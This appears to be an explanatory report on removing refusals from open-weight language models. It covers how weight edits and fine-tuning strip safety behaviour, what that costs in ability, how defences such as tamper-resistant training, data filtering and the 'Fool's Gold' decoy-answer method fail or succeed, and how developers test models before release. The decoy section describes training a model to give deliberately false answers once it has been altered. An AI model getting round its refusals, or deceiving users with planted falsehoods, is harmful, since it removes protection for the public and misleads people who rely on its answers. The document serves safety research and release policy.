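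| Model | Original score | Search-based | Single-pass A | Single-pass B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |
| Mean change | | −7.81 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

Most of the search-based average comes from Yi. For the other two models alone, the average loss is 2.31 points.

No edit changed the score by more than 1.6 points on either MMLU or HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Single-pass method A lost an average of 0.61 points on MMLU, more than it lost on arithmetic. The search-based edit lost 0.78 points on MMLU, so method A's advantage over it is mostly confined to arithmetic.

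The standard error of a test score estimates how far the score would typically move with different questions of the same kind. For GSM8K it was 1.2 to 1.4 points. The standard error of a difference between two scores is larger, and for Yi after the search-based edit it is √(1.25² + 1.38²), or about 1.9 points. Yi's loss of 18.81 points is about ten times that, which is far too large to come from the choice of questions. DeepSeek's loss of 4.47 points is 2.3 times its standard error, and Yi's gain of 1.51 points is smaller than its standard error. These calculations treat the two scores as independent, but both versions of each model answered the same questions, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller.

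The standard errors account for the choice of questions but not for variation between edits. Young made each edited model only once, so Yi's loss could be the result of one unlucky search. In a 2026 study, Young repeated the searches on two small models from a different random starting point, and the refusal rate changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. General ability may also vary between searches.

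The 2025 comparison also doesn't control for how much refusal each method removed. It gives refusal rates for models edited by search, but not for the single-pass versions it benchmarked. The single-pass edits may have preserved arithmetic ability partly because they removed less refusal.

### KL divergence and remaining refusals

For eight models edited by search, the 2025 study reports a correlation of 0.87 between first-token KL divergence and the number of refusals that remained, so the models that changed more tended to refuse more. This is surprising because we would expect a negative correlation if removing more refusals required changing a model more. Qwen2.5-7B and StableLM-2-12B had divergences above 1.6 and still refused 42 and 54 of 100 harmful requests. The other six had divergences below 0.32 and refused between 2 and 25.

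Those two models produce most of the correlation. Without them it falls to about 0.31, which is too weak to mean much with only six models. The count for Qwen may also be too high, because it comes from keyword matching, which flagged far more refusals than a trained classifier did for this model.

The pattern is consistent with some models being hard to edit, so that the search distorts them without removing much refusal. It doesn't show that these two models lost ability, because neither was tested on the benchmarks.

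### Does refusal overlap with arithmetic?

Young suggests that arithmetic suffered most because a model's circuits for mathematical reasoning may overlap with those for refusal. An edit aimed at refusal could then weaken arithmetic too, just as the edit in the projection example weakened a feature that lay partly along the removed direction. But Young didn't test for overlap, and two other edits aimed at refusal left Yi's arithmetic intact.

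Arithmetic scores could also fall more than others without any overlap. Arithmetic problems take several steps, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong, as Young also points out. Suppose every problem has five steps and the model is equally reliable at each. Yi's score of 70.9% before the edit then implies that it got 93.4% of steps right, and its score of 52.1% afterwards implies 87.8%. A drop of less than six points in accuracy per step would therefore lower the final score by almost 19 points. On one-step questions, the score would fall by less than six points.

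Removing a random direction as a control helps separate these explanations. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes this control for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, tested on 1,000 MMLU questions. Removing the refusal direction lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 74.7% to 72.6% and changed the other five scores by at most 0.7 points. Removing a random direction changed no score by more than 0.6 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points, so even the largest change could be due to chance. The test also doesn't measure arithmetic ability, because the models could write little more than a single letter per answer.

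Llama 3.1's loss of accuracy on moral judgements is the clearest sign that refusal overlaps with general abilities, since removing random directions did not cause this loss. Overlap between refusal and arithmetic remains a conjecture.

Edits can also do more general damage. The estimated direction often includes part of the model's average activation on harmless text, and ordinary behaviour may depend on that part. Subtracting a direction from the weights also makes them smaller, which changes the strength of the signals that reach later layers. Newer editing methods are designed to avoid both problems, but Young notes that the evidence for these methods comes mainly from blog posts.

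### Newer models and coding

Young's 2026 study covers ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. Across 42 edited models, the average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Differences of one or two points on a single test are within the noise.

A side experiment produced much larger losses. Four of the models rescale each layer's output in a way that restores part of the removed direction, so Young also tried a version of one edit that corrects for this. The correction reduced refusals in all four, but Gemma-4-31B lost 21.4 points on average and 53.0 on one coding test. OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1 points on average, although the correction lowered its refusal rate by only 3.1 points.

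More complete removal can do less damage to general ability, though. Young also tested edited models that other people had published. For two recent models, these edited versions refused about 1% of harmful requests, and their average test scores stayed within a point of the originals'.

First-token KL divergence did not predict the losses. Its correlation with the change in ability was −0.03 over 56 altered models, and the two models with the largest losses had both met the study's limit on divergence. The measure based on whole answers predicted the losses better, with a correlation of −0.48. Models that differed more from the original on this measure tended to lose more ability.

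Editing can also make a model more useful. In 41 of the 42 models, it reduced refusals of harmless requests, an improvement that the five ability tests don't measure.

### When a judge rewards bad answers

In preference optimisation, training harder on a judge's score makes the model more likely to give answers that the judge scores too highly. The KL penalty normally limits this, but less when its coefficient β is small, because training multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(score/β).

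Suppose a sound answer scores 0.8, a garbled one mistakenly scores 0.9, and the original model was 10,000 times more likely to write the sound answer. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the relative probability of the garbled answer by *e*, or about 2.7, so it stays very rare. With β = 0.01, the factor is *e*^10, or about 22,000, so the model writes the garbled answer more than twice as often as the sound one.

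Selecting altered models by their harmful-compliance scores may have greatly reduced their general ability, but this is largely conjecture. Microsoft's judge-scored models kept nearly all their utility. The nearest demonstration is the *TamperBench* search, where choosing by the StrongREJECT score alone favoured a model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%, although fine-tuning, rather than the selection, caused that fall.

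Young's 2026 searches, which counted refusals by keyword on 100 requests, show a milder version of the problem. The editing method that did best on this count was also the best in only 7 of 12 comparisons when WildGuard graded responses to new requests. Some searches had probably fitted quirks of the keyword list or of the original requests. This shows that optimising a poor measure of refusal can mislead, but not that it reduces general ability.

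### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting directly in experiments on ordinary tasks. Guo and colleagues also measured it directly, and found that Llama's MMLU score fell.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the quality of trivia answers, while weight editing did not. Fine-tuning on safe data caused losses similar to those from harmful data, so the losses don't seem to depend on harmful training examples.

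It is less clear that the fine-tuned models had forgotten anything, since their multiple-choice accuracy held up. They may instead have picked up the style or length of the training answers, or become worse at expressing what they knew. One way to check would be to train them briefly on good answers to unrelated questions. If their trivia answers recovered at once, they had probably kept the knowledge. The trivia test has only 100 questions, so the smallest losses (about 10 points) are less certain than the largest (about 30).

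### Using edited models to measure the cost of safety

Some researchers use edited models to find out how much general ability is lost through safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, examined whether that loss differs between languages. Developers rarely publish versions of their released models without safety training, and base models don't follow instructions well enough for a fair comparison. The researchers therefore used weight-edited versions of four Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 27 to 72 billion parameters.

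Each original model and its edited version answered 300 harmless requests in each of six languages. Many of the requests resembled harmful ones, so that they would trigger the models' safety behaviour. A language model then judged which answer was more helpful. For a language *L*, the safety cost is

cost(*L*) = *P*(the judge prefers the edited model's answer | *L*).

A figure of 50% means the judge has no overall preference. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked about 100 comparisons each. When neither the speakers nor the judge called a tie, the speakers agreed with the judge on the better answer 88% to 93% of the time.

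The loss was generally larger outside English. In a check on three of the models, it averaged about 32% in English, 36% in Chinese, 41% in Thai and 44% in Korean. On the requests that looked most harmful, the differences came mainly from refusals. On the others, refusal rates differed little, and answers lost mostly because they were less informative. Safety training also gave speakers of many of these languages less protection.

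All four averages are below 50%, so the judge preferred the original models overall. Editing may have made the answers somewhat worse, or safety training may have improved them in other ways. Either way, the comparison between languages is fair only if editing does about the same damage in each. Yoon and colleagues checked this with ordinary multilingual tests. The effect of editing on scores in other languages differed from its effect in English by an average of 0.6 to 1.9 points, depending on the model. This is reassuring, although test scores and a judge's preferences are not on the same scale.

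Qwen3-32B was an exception, with its largest loss in English (57.4%). Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that has little effect in other languages. To check the result without editing, they trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 base model on the same multilingual instructions, adding English safety examples for one and ordinary examples for the other. The loss was again largest in English. But this supports the method only for the Qwen3 family, which departs from the main finding, and safety training only in English would naturally affect English most.

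People who edit models sometimes fine-tune them afterwards to restore lost ability. Yoon and colleagues avoided this because it would be unclear which change caused an effect. If an edited and fine-tuned model gave better Korean answers than the original, the improvement could come from removing refusals or from Korean text in the new training data. Similarly, a model that matches its original after both steps may have lost nothing, or lost one ability and gained another.

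### What short benchmarks miss

Most of these tests need only a short answer, but a small rise in the error rate matters much more in long tasks. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.8%, and the model never corrects its mistakes, success on a five-step problem falls only from 99.5% to 99.0%. On a 500-step task, it falls from 61% to 37%.

There is little evidence on long reasoning. Young's 2026 study tested models with their reasoning mode switched off. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) let edited models reason in full before answering MMLU questions. Qwen3-8B kept its score even after several ablations, but Qwen3-14B's score fell for reasons the researchers could not explain. In the short-answer test that included random directions, Qwen3-14B had gained 0.4 points after ablation. The two studies used different edits, so the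 difference doesn't prove that longer reasoning exposed hidden damage, but it is a good reason to test for such damage.

None of these editing studies tested agents, which carry out long series of actions. The closest evidence comes from a study of jailbreaks, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found larger losses on tasks that require more reasoning, and a 40% loss in a preliminary agent test. Many of those jailbreaks forced the model to decode disguised text while it worked, which a model with altered weights doesn't have to do, so the losses from editing could be much smaller.

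A model's decisions can also change without any loss that a benchmark would detect, as in Fafuła's tests of share predictions.

The available results for very large models mostly concern knowledge and short answers. Dombrowski and colleagues tested their fine-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia and multiple-choice questions. Hadetskyi and colleagues tested their edited models, the largest of which has a trillion parameters, on a shortened MMLU. Neither study shows whether a very large model can still complete a long programming task after losing its refusals.

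## Defences and testing before release

A defence for an open-weight model has to be part of the weights, because whoever runs the model can switch off anything outside them. Some defences are meant to make refusal harder to remove. Others are meant to limit the harm if refusal is removed, either by leaving the model without dangerous knowledge or by making its answers too unreliable to use. All of them can make the model worse for ordinary users.

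### Making refusal harder to remove

Standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Extended-refusal training, one of several recent defences reviewed in *Fool's Gold*, instead trains the model to spread a refusal over many token positions. If the first ten tokens of a compliant answer each have a probability of 0.001, fine-tuning has to raise all ten probabilities, rather than just one if only the first token were that unlikely. In principle, this should affect ordinary users little, since only the refusals get longer. But the deeper safety training that Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 did not stop harmful fine-tuning.

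Another approach is to train against simulated tampering. At each step, the developer's software applies an imitation attack to the model and adjusts the weights so that the attacked version still refuses. If θ stands for the weights, *L* for the loss on refusal examples and *A*(θ) for the weights after the imitation attack, training minimises

*L*(θ) + λ*L*(*A*(θ)),

where λ sets how much the attacked version counts. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signals add up to at least 5, and a single direction supplies a signal of 6. Simulated ablation of that direction leaves 0, so the second term is large. Training can reduce it only by building up signals in other directions until they reach 5 on their own.

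The second term covers only the attack the developer simulated. Casper and colleagues point out that existing methods each train against a narrow class of tampering, and suggest that training against a wider mixture of attacks might generalise better. Even the intended attack can partly succeed: according to *Fool's Gold*, one defence that trains against simulated ablation still failed at rates of 0.49 to 0.68 against variants of ablation in tests by the defence's own developers.

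When the expected attack is fine-tuning, the defence imitates it with a short training run. A defence called TAR uses meta-learning, which adjusts the starting weights according to how the model behaves after further training. If each imitated attack took 50 steps, one step of the defence would need roughly 50 times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

Circuit breakers train the model to reroute the activations that normally precede a harmful answer, which disrupts the answer before the model can write it. If harmless requests produce similar activations, circuit breakers can disrupt the answers to those requests too.

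### Defence results in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tested five published defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *TamperBench*, and none withstood all the attacks. After malicious tampering, a version defended with CRL (an extended form of circuit breakers) had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.85, the same as the undefended model. After fine-tuning on harmless data, it held up slightly better than the undefended model, scoring 0.26 against 0.35.

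The TAR version resisted more, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. However, it had lost much of its ability before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and about 0.10 for guessing. Answers in the wrong format account for about 0.08 of the loss, and wrong answers for the rest. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore be lost ability.

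Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models, using the settings from the original papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is worse than guessing, and the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT.

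To check whether unsuitable settings explained the failures, the researchers tuned two of the defences against a much weaker attack that used little training and mostly harmless data. Once tuned, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But every tuned version still reached at least 0.82 under full-strength fine-tuning. A defence like this might help a company that hosts fine-tuning and controls what its customers can do, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

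*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, found that defences built to survive fine-tuning also failed against simpler methods.

Casper and colleagues report that researchers introducing defences often claim resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. The developer has to choose a defence before release, and attackers can then study it and try again as often as they like. Even a defence that survived thousands of steps might add only minutes of work and tens of dollars to an attack. Casper and colleagues conclude that, with enough data and training, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this burdensome enough to matter.

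### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the pretraining data is meant to leave a model with little dangerous knowledge to share once its refusals are gone. Because dangerous documents are rare, a filter can remove more harmless documents than dangerous ones. Suppose one in every 1,000 documents in a collection of a billion is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 950,000 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones, and misses 50,000 dangerous ones. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch more of the 50,000 but remove more harmless text. A slower, more careful classifier could recheck the 11 million flagged documents, which are only about 1% of the collection.

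*Deep Ignorance* filtered its data in several stages like this. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. It greatly reduced the model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and the effect survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning, well beyond what outside testers have confirmed for defences added after pretraining.

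Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field. Casper and colleagues find it less durable for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. Cybersecurity is even harder to filter, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering text would also do little to stop a model from learning skills later through practice, as GLM-5.3 did with software vulnerabilities. A model without the filtered knowledge may still be able to use a document that supplies it.

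OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues report that the company filtered hazardous material out of the model's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cut, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general test scores whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology.

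This is weak evidence against filtering in general. If 200 documents explain a technique, removing half still leaves 100. The comparison is also better evidence about the cut than about the filter, which OpenAI had reused from an earlier model. Wallace and colleagues saw one possible advantage in the result, since attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology data.

Filtering training data can't help a model that has already been trained, and a mistake in the filtering may show up only at the end of a long and expensive training run. Unlearning is meant to avoid both problems by removing knowledge from a finished model. Some methods disrupt the activations that dangerous text produces while trying to leave others unchanged. But Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo the leading methods. Such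 quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights and had only become harder to reach. Methods that withstand more fine-tuning tend to damage general knowledge and fluency.

### Making the answers unreliable

*Fool's Gold*, an August 2026 study by Mark Russinovich, instead proposes a defence based on the assumption that someone will succeed in removing the model's refusals. It trains the model to give fluent but false answers once that happens. The released model should still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones as before. Russinovich also led Microsoft's study of training on a single request.

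The training uses a simulated weight edit. With the edit in place, the model learns to give a decoy, which is an answer with one critical detail changed. Without it, the model learns to keep refusing. In simplified form, the loss is

loss = −log *p*<sub>edited</sub>(decoy) − log *p*<sub>released</sub>(refusal) + λ*D*,

where *D* is the KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts. Both probabilities come from the same weights, once with the simulated edit and once without. A second stage uses DPO, still under the simulated edit, to rank false answers above any usable ones that the model continues to produce.

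A test with a harmless marker phrase showed that a model can learn to behave differently depending on whether it has been edited. Russinovich trained some copies of Qwen3-14B to write the phrase while a simulated edit was active, and others to write it while the simulated edit was inactive. Russinovich then applied a fresh edit to both groups. The first group wrote the phrase in 0.55% of answers before the edit and 99.98% after it. The second group wrote it in 78.31% of answers before the edit and 0.14% after it.

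The main experiment used chemical and biological hazards. A language-model judge checked the critical details in each answer and looked for fatal flaws, meaning errors that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. To pass, a defended model needed fatal flaws in at least 40% of its answers after refusal removal. It also had to keep its refusals beforehand and lose very little on harmless requests and arithmetic. Seven of the eight models passed. These are the shares of answers with fatal flaws after refusal removal:

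| Model | Defended | Undefended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 19% |
| gemma-4-31B | 86% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65% | 7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (failed) | 20% | 14% |

The undefended column matters because models make mistakes even without the defence. Nearly half of the undefended gpt-oss-20b's answers had a fatal flaw, so the defence raised the share of flawed answers by only 27 percentage points, compared with 84 for gemma-4-31B.

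The usual measures of attack success barely detect this effect. On the StrongREJECT requests closest to these hazards, the defended Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 after refusal removal, and the undefended one scored 0.79. But 91% of the defended model's answers had fatal flaws, compared with 32% of the undefended model's. Training the defended model to comply, using judge scores that don't reward correctness, did not remove its false answers.

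### Where the deception fails

An attacker can ask the same question many times. If 51% of answers have a fatal flaw and answers are independent, the chance that at least one of five has no such flaw is 97%. If 90% are fatally flawed, the chance is 41%. The defence therefore relies on the attacker being unable to tell sound answers from flawed ones.

*Fool's Gold* reports how often 64 answers to the same request were enough to recover a fully correct procedure. The rate was 8.3% for Qwen3-14B, 25% for gemma-4-31B and 62.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Each figure comes from only 24 requests, so 8.3% means two requests. The true rates may also be higher, because the test compared answers with one reference procedure and could count a valid alternative as a failure.

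The size of the effect also depends on the judge. An expert who checked a sample of the verdicts without seeing the judge's labels agreed with most of the fatal ones, but was stricter about the answers the judge had passed. Because the expert was also stricter about undefended models' answers, correcting for this roughly halved the defence's estimated benefit.

The defence also assumes that the attacker has no other source for the missing facts. When Russinovich tested it with outside information available, the share of fatally flawed answers from Qwen3-14B fell from 83% to 30%. Jailbreaks don't trigger the false answers, because they leave the weights unchanged. The method also doesn't work for a model whose original weights are already public, since an attacker can use those instead.

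### The danger of planting false answers

A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. For example, false instructions for handling a dangerous chemical could cause an accident that the correct instructions would have avoided. Russinovich had a sample of 448 answers checked for this risk. The check flagged 6.9% of the defended models' answers as potentially more hazardous because of their errors, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

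People with legitimate reasons for using an altered model could also receive the false answers. On Qwen3-14B, the false answers spread to other harmful procedures that the training had not covered, so a security researcher might get plausible but false information about a subject far from chemistry or biology. Someone who downloads an altered copy may not know that the original had this defence. In gpt-oss-20b, confident wrong answers to harmless questions about laboratory protocols rose by about five percentage points before anyone had tampered with the model.

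*Fool's Gold* proposes a notice in the documentation of any defended release. The notice would protect careful users but also warn attackers. The defence should still keep some value, because knowing that many answers are false doesn't reveal which ones. The same training method could also plant misleading behaviour for worse purposes. When the paper was published, Russinovich had released none of the defended models, and the paper says that safe use would need stronger checks on the false answers than it provides. A developer who adopted the method now would accept a known risk to some users in return for a benefit that varies widely between models.

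### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Many developers have tested an open model's safety by measuring how often the released version refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that safety tests must also cover the changes a malicious group could realistically make, including fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues carried out that assessment before OpenAI released the models in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking, a step most studies of refusal removal do not include.

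The altered model did much better than the released version on some biology tests. The released version scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused them all, while the altered model scored higher than human experts. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. In outside tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, the open model in that comparison.

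The extra training in hacking achieved little. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from handling long tasks badly, such as by using time and tools poorly, and the short extra training didn't fix this.

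OpenAI used these results to assess whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. An internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached that level. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

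Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models without giving those models the same malicious training. The others would probably have done better with it, so the test may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. The test could also have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do, because the training dataset was fairly small, the tools were simple, and later attackers may have better methods.

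A more basic problem is that comparing each release with those before it can hide a large total change. If ten models in a row each score 3 points above the previous best, no single release looks significant, but together they raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend judging absolute risk as well as the risk that a release adds.

### Later practice

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab also reported such tests for Inkling, which it released in July. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists fine-tuning as one of the purposes of publishing the weights, so the developer was inviting users to make the kind of change that can also remove refusals.

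The tests appear in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company ran its own safety tests, including a fine-tuning study to find the worst-case capabilities, and gave four outside organisations early access. Each had its own subject:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users.
- FAR.AI tested dangerous weapons knowledge and hacking.
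- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open models. OpenAI made the same kind of comparison, which has the same weakness if every developer relies on it. Thinking Machines Lab also considered whether features such as easy customisation would make harmful abilities more accessible, which a capability score alone would not measure.

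Governments can also test models before release, but a poor result doesn't necessarily stop the release. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights even though British and American testers had found that its safeguards were weak.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also learn from how people use a model before publishing the weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a release that might begin with monitored access for a small group, widen to the public and then allow fine-tuning on the company's servers. The company could watch for misuse and withdraw access at any of these stages. Defenders would also get time to find and fix weaknesses, as they did when Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview.

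The company followed part of this plan in November. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a 594-billion-parameter model that was available at first only through Tinker, the company's hosted fine-tuning service. The weights were to follow a week later, after outside safety testing. A week is long enough to withhold the weights if testers find something alarming, but too short to see how misuse develops or for many organisations to strengthen their defences. The company also has a commercial interest in the hosted-only period, which brings customers to Tinker.

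Casper and colleagues also discuss technical forms of partial release. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers so that nobody else could run the whole model. This slows the model down, because data has to pass back and forth for every token, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also encrypt the model so that it runs only on approved inputs, but so far this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models that would need it.

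### What tamper testing could ask of developers

One argument for open weights is that they can improve safety. By examining and altering open models, researchers discovered that refusal depends on only a few directions in a model's activations and the first few tokens of its response. Thinking Machines Lab says that the winning team in a US government cybersecurity competition fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws, and that OpenAI built safety classifiers from the gpt-oss weights. Open models also let people inspect and change choices that a few companies would otherwise control, and let organisations such as Hugging Face analyse sensitive data on their own machines.

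Testing altered versions doesn't require a developer to give up any of this. It can support a release by showing that a model adds little danger even without its refusals, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss. The main objection is cost. A small laboratory can't afford the training that OpenAI carried out, and nobody can test every possible alteration. Casper and colleagues also note that there is no standard procedure, which lets developers choose tests that make their models look safer than they are.

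A basic version of the test would be much cheaper. Removing refusals costs very little for most models, so any developer able to train a model could measure what a copy without refusals can do. Developers could reserve further training in a dangerous field for models that do well on this first test. The expensive testing would then fall mostly on the developers of the most capable models, who are best able to afford it.

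Deciding what result should stop a release is harder. A developer can delay publishing weights but can't recall them once they are out, which favours waiting when the evidence is unclear. However, waiting leaves defenders and researchers without the model, and a competitor may publish a similar one in the meantime. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that it hasn't yet set out what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, or what should halt the process.
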